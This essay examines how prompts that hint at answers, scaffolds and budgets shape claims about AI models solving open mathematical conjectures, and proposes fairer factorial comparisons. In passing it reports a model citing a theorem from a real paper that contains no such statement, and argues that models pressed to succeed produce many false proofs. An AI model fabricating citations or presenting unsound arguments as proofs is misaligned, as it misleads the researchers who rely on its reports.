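Xiao Ma told GPT-5.5 Pro that someone had already disproved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's internal model had to find the disproof without knowing one existed. Erik Hoel treats this difference as minor, since a user could easily tell the model the same thing about any problem. But someone working on an open problem doesn't know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, or whether the work will lead anywhere. If that uncertainty is a large part of the difficulty, GPT-5.5 Pro had a much easier task than the internal model.

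### From the bare problem to the full solution

Hints range from a single word to the whole answer. The table orders them by how much they reveal and lists the known runs at each level.

| What the prompt gives the model | Known runs |
|---|---|
| The bare problem | OpenAI's internal model on the unit distance conjecture, with a request for a proof or a disproof |
| The news that someone has solved it | No clear case |
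| Which way it went | GPT-5.5 Pro on the unit distance conjecture, with further help from Ma's choice among its ideas |
| The field or method behind the solution | Gemini 2.5 Pro on two Olympiad problems, with advice to try induction on one and analytic geometry on the other |
| The key theorem | No clear case |
| The full solution, to check | 14 models that received the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |

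Too little is public about the runs with Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Codex, or about Lin and colleagues' run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge how much the prompts revealed about the answer.

A prompt can also contain a hint that nobody notices. Morrison gives a formal version of the problem in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, on the website of the Lean language. A prompt that includes this title along with the problem reveals that the conjecture is false.

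### Why the news alone can help

Knowing that a problem has been solved removes a good reason to give up on it. Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 10% chance that a solution is within reach and that, if it is, each hour of work has a 20% chance of finding it. The first hour then has a 2% chance of success. After ten fruitless hours, the chance that a solution is within reach has fallen to about 1%, so the next hour has only a 0.2% chance of success and it makes sense to stop. If the mathematician knew that a solution was within reach, every further hour would still have a 20% chance. The news therefore matters most after many failed attempts, which famous problems have usually had.

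A solved problem may still be out of reach, since the known proof may be hundreds of pages long or the work of a much stronger model. But news of a solution can change how people spend their time. After OpenAI's disproof, Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years*, Bloom had already thought about that problem quite a bit, and he remarked that people try harder once they know that something might be possible. They also had a new technique to try, so the news doesn't fully explain their success.

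Unlike knowing that an answer exists, a reputation for difficulty can make a problem less likely to be solved. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people consider it hard. Language models learn from what people write, so they may pick up these reputations too.

### Which side to work on

GPT-5.5 Pro also learned from Ma's hint to look for a counterexample. If a model would otherwise devote a share s of its effort to that search, learning that a counterexample exists lets it devote all of its effort, which multiplies the effort on the search by 1/s. The information is worth log₂(1/s) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For a model that would otherwise devote a tenth of its effort to disproof, the hint multiplies that effort by ten and is worth about 3.3 bits.

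When success rates are low, they grow roughly in proportion to effort. If GPT-5.5 Pro found the disproof in 20% of runs when it spent all its effort looking for one, it would find it in about 2% of runs with a tenth of the effort. The hint could then account for a tenfold difference in success rates even if the models were equally capable. It could account for more if the disproof takes a long stretch of unbroken work, because a tenth of the effort might then achieve nothing.

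For the mathematicians, knowing whether to prove or disprove the conjecture was certainly worth more than one bit. Timothy Gowers writes in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that he had thought a little about the problem but never considered trying to disprove it. He had been persuaded by progress on a related conjecture of Erdős, about how few different distances n points can determine. The unit distance conjecture implies this weaker one, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved almost completely, so it seemed likely that someone would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too. But a false statement can have true consequences, so the proof of the weaker conjecture was only modest evidence for the stronger one.

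Morrison points to more evidence that had favored the conjecture, a 2025 theorem about other ways of measuring distance. With a typical one in the plane, n points have at most about n log₂ n pairs at distance 1, which is even fewer than Erdős's conjecture allows. Ordinary distance turned out to be an exception. Erdős always believed the conjecture, although his $500 prize covered a proof or a disproof. Bloom thinks that most people who worked on the problem tried to prove the conjecture.

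A scaffold can make this bias worse. Lin and colleagues warn that when their system merges many variants of one idea, it may drop a less common direction before exploring it properly. If most copies of a model try to prove a conjecture, merging could eliminate the few attempts to refute it.

However, a user who doesn't know whether a statement is true can get most of the benefit of knowing by having the model spend half its effort on a proof and half on a counterexample. The search for a counterexample then gets half the effort instead of a tenth, and the hint could at most double that. Gowers uses similar reasoning in a proposed measure of how hard a proof is. If experts need a hint of k bits and then time t to reconstruct a proof, its difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because they could instead try all 2^k possible hints. On this measure, a short hint adds little to what a solver could do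 alone, while a 30-bit hint would take about a billion tries to replace.

### What the original run shows

OpenAI asked the model for a proof or a disproof, which at least raised the possibility that the conjecture was false. *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary of the model's reasoning published by OpenAI, shows the model considering both answers in its opening pages. The model tries several constructions, including one based on roots of unity (complex numbers with a power equal to 1), and finds that none beats Erdős's grid. It also reviews the standard methods for proving an upper bound and finds them too weak. It then notes that any extreme arrangement could have coordinates in a number field of enormous degree, and considers whether this is a "source of possible counterexamples".

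The number theorist Arul Shankar, another contributor to the companion paper, noticed that a significant majority of the internal model's thoughts went into constructing a counterexample. If the share was 75%, telling the model that a counterexample existed would have increased the effort spent on finding one by only a third, which is worth about 0.4 bits. This suggests that the hint would have made little difference.

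But this was a successful run, and runs that concentrate on a counterexample are more likely to succeed. Suppose that half of the model's runs give 10% of their effort to disproof and the other half give 80%. If success is proportional to effort, eight out of nine successful runs will come from the second half. Someone who read one of those would conclude that the hint could raise the success rate by only a quarter, but it would more than double the average rate. The unsuccessful runs would show how often the model chose the right side, but OpenAI has not released them.

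Knowing the direction also left most of the work undone. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had briefly looked for a counterexample, reports in the companion paper that Boris Alexeev suggested using a changing family of number fields whose degree stays bounded. Tsimerman thought of letting the degree grow as well, but found this "very scary" because such constructions are hard to control and often fail. He had the direction and roughly the right approach but made no progress. Gowers asked Sawin what further hint would have helped an expert. Sawin suggested using fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size, but even that hint would probably not have made the rest routine.

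GPT-5.5 Pro covered this remaining distance after Ma hinted at the direction and chose among its ideas. If it offered five ideas, a program could do without Ma's help by pursuing all five and working on both sides, which would take about ten times the compute, not counting the work of checking. On these assumptions, Ma's help saved a lot of money, but a tenfold difference in compute is small compared with the gap between a model that can carry out the argument and one that can't.

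### Experiments that measure hints

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful of the recent experiments on hints, reported in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*. They took problems with known answers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a roadmap of intermediate goals, or "milestones", for each. They then tested six models, with between 8 billion and 671 billion weights, on 354 problems. Each model tried every problem eight times without help, eight times with the roadmap, and eight times with the roadmap and the correct answer to each milestone. A program checked the answers, and a set of eight attempts counted as a success if at least one was correct.

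Other tests gave the models misleading or general help, to check that any gain came from the content of the roadmap and not just from a longer prompt. The table shows how many problems two models with 8 billion weights solved. Wang and colleagues gave the first model extra training. The second tried 38 problems from the AIME contest that it had failed to solve in an earlier test.

| Help given | First model, 354 problems | Second model, 38 AIME problems |
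|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 2 |
| General advice to work in steps | 96 | 5 |
| Roadmap for a different problem | 78 | 5 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 | 17 |
| Correct roadmap, wrong milestone answers | 119 | 14 |
| Correct roadmap, correct milestone answers | 140 | 15 |

The correct roadmap helped both models, while general advice helped little or not at all. On the AIME problems, adding the milestone answers to the roadmap didn't help further, so the benefit apparently came from knowing which steps to take.

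Across all six models, the two kinds of help together added between 11 and 22 percentage points to the share of problems solved. That comparison overstates the effect of the help, because a model that failed without it then had 16 further attempts, some of which would have succeeded by luck.

Even with the full roadmap and the milestone answers, the models failed on many problems whose separate steps they could do. This happened on 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, or 24–37% after Wang and colleagues removed likely grading errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times when given both answers. The larger gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help. A hint can supply a missing idea, but the model still has to build a solution from it. An earlier model that turns a short hint into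 a complete disproof therefore shows considerable ability of its own.

These results come from problems chosen partly because a small model could do each step but couldn't solve the whole problem, so a roadmap could help a lot. The models tested are also far weaker than GPT-5.5 Pro.

Hints can also make up for a large difference in training compute. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution to grade-school mathematics problems, with the final answer removed. In one family of models, those trained with less than 10^22 arithmetic operations got at most 2% of the problems right without help. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with only 9 × 10^18 operations got more than 7% right, which was better than unaided models trained with over a hundred times as much compute. Showing more words chosen at random from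 the whole solution steadily improved results, whereas showing the opening of the solution helped little until most of it was visible.

Stronger models generally stayed ahead when all models had the same hint, and the gaps between very weak models widened. One hinted attempt per problem ranked the very weak models about as accurately as five or six unhinted attempts. Developers could use hints to compare an earlier model with a newer one on problems that neither can solve without them.

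Newer models still benefit from hints, at least on puzzles. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), removing the hints from 40 puzzles lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15. Almost all of the loss was on puzzles with two or more hints, and removing a single hint changed the scores by less than 5 points. In *H$^2$R* (2026), hints later in the argument helped more. Giving eight models the answer to an early sub-question raised accuracy by 5.5% on average, compared with 8% for the answer to the sub-question just before the final question.

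Hints don't help every system. In *MathAdv* (2026), hints in ordinary language helped two general-purpose DeepSeek models write Lean proofs but substantially lowered the scores of two specialised provers. An older specialised system that fails with a hint might therefore have done better without it.

None of these experiments tested the hint that Ma used, which was only that a disproof exists. Someone could test it by running GPT-5.5 Pro a hundred times on OpenAI's original prompt and a hundred times on the same prompt with one sentence added to give the hint, then comparing the success rates.

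### When the solution itself gets through

Once a proof is public, a model may get the full solution, rather than just a hint, from its training data, a web search or text the user pastes into the prompt. Using a model with an early enough knowledge cutoff and switching off search deals with the first two. Blocking only the page with the proof isn't enough, because a single headline reveals which way the answer goes. These controls also work only for a limited time, because newer models can learn the published proof in training.

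The Jacobian conjecture shows how much difference the full solution makes. Alpöge's counterexample sends each point (x, y, z) to a point with three coordinates:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term that contains x or y vanishes. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

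F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), needs no new calculation. Changing the signs of x and y leaves F₁ unchanged and flips the signs of F₂ and F₃, which are both zero here. All three points therefore map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so F has no inverse. The remaining step is to check that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which is tedious by hand but takes algebra software a moment.

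Shortly after the announcement, a blogger sent the formula, the determinant and the three points to 14 models without web search. Seven confirmed the counterexample. Five wrongly argued that the determinant was not constant, one ran out of space, and Claude Opus 4.8 asked for more information. One try per model is little evidence about any of them, but the results show that models can fail even when they are given the formula. Confirming it shows that a model can do algebra, but is almost no evidence of whether the model could have found the map.

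Around the same time, John D. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture before the counterexample appeared. As Cook recounts in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Claude objected that nobody had found a counterexample and the problem was still open. The new result had evidently not reached that model through its training or a search. Anyone running a control could first ask the same question in a separate conversation, as a quick check for leakage. Claude also told Cook that mathematicians were divided on the conjecture. If so, learning whether the conjecture was true or false gave them only about one bit of information, much less than for the unit distance conjecture.

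Knowing a solution also distorts people's judgement of how hard it was to find. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the Jacobian conjecture since 1985, later looked for a way to reach the counterexample without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), he does this with little more than algebra, making the "simplest choice" at each step. He starts from the third coordinate, x + x²y + x³z, and assumes that the other two contain z only to the first power. The determinant is then a quadratic polynomial in z. Setting the coefficients of z² and z to zero, and the remaining part to a constant, eventually fixes all the unknown numbers. The result is Alpöge's map with the variables rescaled.

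But the starting point came from the counterexample. Van den Essen's former student Stefan Maubach had noticed that Alpöge's third coordinate factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). No coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can factor in this way. This led van den Essen to choose a third coordinate of the same shape, and the map at the end showed that his later choices were good ones. If there were six such choices with five reasonable options each, someone without the answer would face 15,625 combinations, nearly all of which would fail. Each successful step could still look natural afterwards. Tsimerman similarly warns that people will be tempted to call the unit distance proof obvious now that they have read it.

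### Telling a model that every problem is solved

Hoel responds that the hint can be automated. If a model works better when told that a solution exists, a program can add that statement to every problem, whether or not it is true. OpenAI did something similar in its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture.

The program would have to try both sides, telling the model in one run that the conjecture is true and in another that it is false. If it had only followed expert opinion in early 2026, it would have told the model that the unit distance conjecture was true, and the model might have stopped looking for a counterexample. With one run for each side, at least half of the runs would be spent looking for a proof or counterexample that doesn't exist. False guidance can also keep a model from finding a correct solution. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a roadmap for the wrong problem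 reduced the number of problems that the first model solved from 96 to 78.

The larger drawback is more false proofs. A model that isn't allowed to give up will sometimes produce a bad argument instead of admitting failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tries 1,000 open problems. With the bare prompts, it returns 10 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones, and gives up on the rest. When told that every problem has been solved, it returns 30 correct proofs and 600 wrong ones. If an expert charges $500 to read each proof, the cost of checking rises from $5,500 to $10,500 per correct proof, and the 20 additional correct proofs cost $13,000 each. That may be a good price for a famous conjecture, but not for most of the problems.

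Asking the model both to prove and to disprove a statement provides an easy, rough check on its reliability. If both arguments look convincing, at least one must be wrong, and the more often this happens, the less its other answers should be trusted.

When software can test each answer, as it can with proposed counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture, false answers take almost no effort to reject, so Hoel's program would be well worth running.

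## What happens when several models get the same problems and the same budget

Ma's exchange with GPT-5.5 Pro and OpenAI's original run differed in the prompt, the amount of human help and probably the compute, so comparing them can't show how much the two models differ in ability. A fairer comparison gives every model the same problems, tools and budget, and counts failures too. If the newer model still does better, better elicitation can't fully explain its lead.

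### Five models on 68 open conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark Adamczewski and Bloom introduced in September 2026, comes closest to such a comparison. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his catalogue of open problems, looking for the most interesting and difficult ones. A model can resolve a conjecture by proving or disproving it, so the task doesn't reveal whether the conjecture is true. The model has to write its argument in Lean, and a program then checks that the argument proves exactly the intended statement.

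All the models worked in the same scaffold, with a command line, algebra software, helper copies of themselves and an offline archive of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, which ended when it found a proof, spent $300 or had worked for 72 hours. This design addresses most of Tao's complaints, because the organisers fixed the problems and the budget in advance and nobody helped the models.

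A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also resolved none.

One of Astra's two successes was on problem 74, which concerns colouring the points of a graph so that points joined by an edge get different colours. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi considered graphs in which any n points form a subgraph that can be made bipartite by deleting at most f(n) edges. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grows. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if f(n) grows slowly enough. The run cost $218 and took 15 hours.

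The other success was on problem 126, which asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. For the set 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Turán proved in 1934 that the number of primes is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster than log n. Astra found one for $247 in 16 hours. Its best proof, including later attempts, shows that the number of primes is at least a constant times √n.

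Astra initially had a larger budget than the other models. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to cost $300 had cost between $545 and $572. They then recalculated the cost of every attempt at the true prices and counted a solution only if it had cost $300 or less. This removed one success, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405.

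The correction is fair to the other models, since an attempt that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with the smaller one. But the tool that displayed Astra's remaining budget also used the wrong prices, so it showed about $140 left when Astra had already spent its $300. With the right figure, Astra might have paced its work differently and solved more or fewer problems, and the correction can't account for that.

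### How much two solutions can show

Astra solved two problems, 74 and 126, and GPT-5.5 solved none, which is weak evidence of a difference between the models. If they were equally good, either model would have been equally likely to be the only one to solve each of these problems, so the probability that Astra solved both would be 1 in 4. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, also gives about 25%. By the rule of three, GPT-5.5's average success rate on these conjectures could be as high as 4%, above Astra's observed 3%.

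Repeated attempts provide much better evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom later made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the scaffold. The table includes these attempts and the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
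| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problems 74 and 126 stand out because Astra solved them in the benchmark run, so counting that run as evidence of Astra's reliability on them would be circular. Excluding that run, Astra solved problem 74 in all five attempts and problem 126 in all three. The other four models each tried both problems once, and all eight attempts failed. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight attempts from the total of 16, so if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that all eight successes would be Astra's is 1 in 12,870.

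That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because it assumes the two problems are equally hard. Calculating the chance for each problem separately and multiplying the results gives 1 in 4,410. The comparison also pools four models from two developers. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.5 alone, which made only one attempt at each problem, gives 1 in 24 by the same calculation. Astra's extra attempts also had larger budgets and sometimes a different scaffold. The larger budgets probably mattered little, since every solution to these two problems cost less than $300.

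Astra is therefore almost certainly more reliable on these two problems than the older models as a group, and probably more reliable than GPT-5.5. It also didn't rely on a single idea for either problem. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of problem 74, and three among its four proofs of problem 126.

### What nobody gave the older models

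Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, including about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom report no repeated attempts by the other models. It would therefore be unfair to compare the five conjectures Astra eventually resolved with the older models' zero.

A single attempt can miss problems that a model is able to solve. Astra failed on problems 548 and 571 in the benchmark run but solved each in another attempt. Its proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is short. An older model with a 10% chance of solving each of ten of the 68 conjectures would have a 35% chance of scoring zero in one run. The benchmark therefore can't rule out that older models occasionally succeed, as Ma may have done with GPT-5.5 Pro.

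Testing whether GPT-5.5 can solve problems 74 and 126 would be cheap, since twenty attempts at each would cost at most $12,000 in total. If all of them failed, its success rate on each problem would probably be below 14%. Astra's five successes in five attempts at problem 74 suggest that its rate there is above 55%. If GPT-5.5 succeeded once or twice, that would show that it has the ability but that Astra is far more reliable.

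More problems have since become available for such a test. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, according to the running list for the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Every model tested by then had a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions existed, so none of them can have learned the solutions in training. Twenty attempts by GPT-5.5 at each of the 17 would cost at most $102,000. The newer models would also need fresh runs, because their earlier successes helped determine which problems are on the list.

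GPT-5.5 also ran without the Pro setting that Ma had used, so its score of zero at $300 per problem doesn't show how the same weights would perform in OpenAI's own parallel setup.

Another difficulty is that the benchmark tests skill at both mathematics and writing Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version of the unit distance disproof was so long mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the original paper could simply cite. If that conjecture had been among the 68, the model that disproved it would almost certainly not have finished the Lean version for $300.

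Astra may therefore have beaten Sol partly because it writes better Lean. Someone could test this by giving Sol one of Astra's proofs of problem 126, written in ordinary language, and asking Sol to formalise it in Lean. Those proofs are fairly short and use elementary methods. If Sol could do this within the budget, it probably lacked the argument rather than skill in Lean.

### A smaller lead on easier conjectures

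Older models could still succeed on easier problems under the same Lean requirement. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number sequences. Google DeepMind had used its Gemini model to select the conjectures and write them in Lean. Most of them had probably received little attention. Claude Fable 5 proved one for $86, showing that the remainders from dividing each of 1², 2², ..., n² by n never add up to more than (n² − 1)/2.

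Some models tried all 492 conjectures with up to $50 for each, and all five tried a random sample of 100 with up to $200 for each.

| Model | All 492, up to $50 each | Sample of 100, up to $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 36–41%, depending on the scaffold |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 36–41%, depending on the scaffold |
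| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 28–29%, depending on the scaffold |

The two newest models in this test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, led Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by only a few percentage points. Each score on the sample has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could explain the lead. Adamczewski found that success rose by roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, spending about 2.5 times as much on an older model would make up a 4-point lead, which suggests that the newer models are modestly cheaper to use rather than able to prove things the older ones can't.

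Successful attempts were cheap, averaging $6 for GPT-5.5, but failures cost much more. If every failed attempt used its full $50 budget, GPT-5.5 spent nearly $150 for each conjecture it resolved.

More elaborate scaffolds did not raise the models' scores above those from a simple loop with a few tools. Adamczewski tested three of the models with helper copies, a memory and a to-do list, and separately with the archive of 476,000 papers. The result seems to conflict with the large gain that Lin and colleagues got from their Colosseum scaffold. One possible reason is that the simple loop could already run each draft through Lean and see the errors, while Colosseum worked in ordinary language and had to use other copies of the model to look for mistakes.

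The comparison with DeepMind's own system, AlphaProof Nexus, is harder to interpret. AlphaProof Nexus develops a population of partial proofs and keeps building on the most promising. It had resolved 44 of the 492 conjectures, or 9%, at a similar cost per success. But it relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out two months before GPT-5.5 and three months before Claude Opus 4.8. The simple loop may have done better because it was simple or because it used newer models. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro in the simple loop would help show which.

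Some of the 492 conjectures were also easier in Lean than their authors intended. One was that a sequence matches another sequence published elsewhere, but the Lean version defined the other sequence as a copy of the first, and a model proved it for $3. Errors like this probably help all the models about equally, which makes the differences between them look smaller.

### Why the gap depends on the difficulty

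Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved more than 40% of the sampled sequence conjectures but none of Bloom's 68 problems. A test can be too easy or too hard to show a difference between two models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, takes this into account. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and chooses the values that best fit the known scores. The predicted score is

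1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

The same improvement in capability raises a benchmark score by different amounts, depending on the old model's score. Suppose that s is 1 and a new model's capability is one unit higher than its predecessor's. The new model should score 73% on a benchmark where the old one scores 50%, 96% where it scores 90%, and 2.7% where it scores 1%. With 68 problems, that last gain means about two solutions on average instead of fewer than one, a difference that a single run could easily miss.

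Pooling many tests makes an index less noisy and makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. However, an index of general ability can't show whether an earlier model would have found a particular proof, and its component scores may come from different scaffolds and budgets.

The difference between models can be large on a test of suitable difficulty, such as Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. All three ran in Epoch AI's standard scaffold at the highest reasoning effort, so a better scaffold can't explain the gap between the two Claude models, but they may have used different amounts of compute. The problems also have known answers, so they are a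 different kind of test from an open conjecture.

Two runs can get equal scores by solving different problems, even when the model is the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on an earlier, 48-problem version of that tier. Each run solved six problems, but only four were the same, so together they solved eight. The same results from two different models would therefore not show that each could solve problems the other couldn't.

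### The same model with and without a scaffold

First Proof, the test with unpublished solutions, avoids the Lean problem because experts read proofs written in ordinary language. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how each system did on the ten problems of the second round, held in late May and June. The 30 referees judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

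| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness, from UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| Momus, from Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) stresses that the seven problems solved in this round are a total across the systems, so no single system scored 70%. The UCLA scaffold solved the same five problems as GPT-5.5 Pro alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil solved two that GPT-5.5 Pro alone had failed. Errors in OpenAI's service kept it from answering one that GPT-5.5 Pro had solved, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it would probably have solved that one too.

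First Proof gave the systems the same problems but set no limit on tokens, so their budgets differed. The money spent on ProofCouncil would have paid for about 27 runs of GPT-5.5 Pro on all ten problems. If GPT-5.5 Pro had a 10% chance in each attempt of solving a problem it had failed, it would have had a 94% chance of solving that problem at least once in 27 attempts. A fair comparison would therefore give GPT-5.5 Pro 27 attempts and some way of choosing the best answer.

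Before this round, the problem writers tested their problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 at its highest ordinary setting, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten. GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the same weights as GPT-5.5, then passed five. Part of that difference comes from selection, because the organisers used the early trials to discard problems that were too easy. The prompts may also have differed. But the result is a good reason not to treat GPT-5.5's zero on FrontierMath Erdős as a score for GPT-5.5 Pro.

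In October, First Proof (2026) reported a third round, which tested GPT-6 Astra alone and a version of ProofCouncil built on it. Together, the two rounds come close to testing each model with and without the same scaffold.

| | GPT-5.5 Pro, second round | GPT-6 Astra, third round |
|---|---|---|
| Model on its own | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10, or 7 with the lost problem, for $3,186 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

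At face value, the newer model and the scaffold each raised the number of problems solved by about two. On its own, the newer model cost about $5 per solved problem, compared with $23 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

But the two rounds used different problems and scoring rules, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling them. Also, with only ten problems, two equally good models would produce a rise from five to seven or more about a third of the time. First Proof could make the comparison much fairer by running GPT-5.5 Pro on the October problems with search off, since the model's training ended long before the solutions came out. Running the model would cost little, but experts would have to grade ten more proofs.

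A scaffold and a large budget did not make up for a weak model. One system in the third round used Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. It cost about $2,000 to run, and every answer it submitted had major errors. Momus did almost as badly in the second round, though technical faults disrupted its run.

### Separating the model from the scaffold and the budget

An experiment could measure what a new model contributes by varying the model (earlier or newer), the scaffold (plain or improved) and the budget (low or high), and testing all eight combinations on the same problems. This setup, called a factorial design, shows the separate effect of each change and whether that effect depends on the others.

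An example with invented success rates shows why the dependence matters. The budget is the same throughout.

| | Plain scaffold | Improved scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Newer model | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| Gain from the model | 20 points | 10 points | |

Changing both the model and the scaffold raises the success rate from 5% to 40%, a gain of 35 points. Changing the model adds 20 points if it is done first, but only 10 if the scaffold has already been improved. Both figures are correct, so no single number measures how much of the improvement is due to the model. The two changes' separate gains add up to 45 points, more than their joint gain, because they partly fix the same weakness, perhaps a failure to notice mistakes.

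Comparing only two of the four results can lead to opposite conclusions. A company could report an eightfold gain by comparing its new model in the improved scaffold with the old model in the plain one. But the old model in the improved scaffold beats the new model in the plain one, 30% to 25%, so a sceptic could conclude that the old model is better. Comparing Ma's reproduction with OpenAI's disproof resembles the sceptic's comparison, because the earlier model had help and the newer one did not.

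A better scaffold can also widen the gap between models. One that has a model look for its own mistakes may help little until the model can recognise them. Suppose it raises an earlier model's success rate from 2% to 4% and a newer model's from 10% to 50%. Switching to the newer model then adds 8 percentage points with the plain scaffold and 46 with the improved one. Most of the total gain, from 2% to 50%, comes from combining the new model with the improved scaffold, so a test with the plain scaffold would badly underestimate the new model.

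The plain scaffold must be allowed to spend as much as the improved one, for instance by making repeated attempts and having the model choose the best. Otherwise the results would not separate the effect of a better scaffold from the effect of extra compute. With budgets of $30 and $300 per problem, running all eight combinations once on 100 problems would cost at most $132,000, much less than Epoch AI spent on Astra's attempts.

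Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 25% one takes about 50 attempts with each model, so a hundred attempts per combination would be enough. Distinguishing 30% from 40% takes about 350 attempts with each model. Ten problems with one attempt each, as in First Proof, can reliably show only very large differences.

The solutions should stay secret until every run is over. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20, which made it possible to check whether the access helped. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 and five of the 20 over its two runs, so there is no sign that it did.

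Grading is the hardest part to scale up. Eight hundred proofs in ordinary language would need far more than 30 referees, and an automatic grader might miss some of the worst errors. On one of First Proof's problems, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper that contains no such statement. Requiring proofs in Lean would catch this, but would again make it hard to separate mathematical skill from skill at writing Lean. As a compromise, every system could write in ordinary language, and the same separate model could translate all the proofs into Lean. Translation would still fail on some correct proofs, but no system would gain from writing better Lean itself.

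First Proof plans its next round for January 2027. It could fill the gaps in its comparison by running GPT-5.5 Pro, alone and in ProofCouncil, on the same new problems as the latest model. Those two systems cost about $3,300 together in the second round, and including them again would give the referees 20 more proofs to read.

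## What the dispute changes for safety tests and company claims

Whether GPT-5.5 Pro could already disprove the unit distance conjecture matters little for safety. But developers also test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems, and choose safeguards based on the results. If testers don't draw out such an ability, users may find it after release with a better prompt or scaffold.

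When an earlier model reproduces a new model's proof, the new model looks less impressive. If it reproduces a dangerous ability instead, the concern is that people may have had access to that ability for months without the safeguards it called for. If the earlier model fails to reproduce the ability, the developer can still act before the new model comes out.

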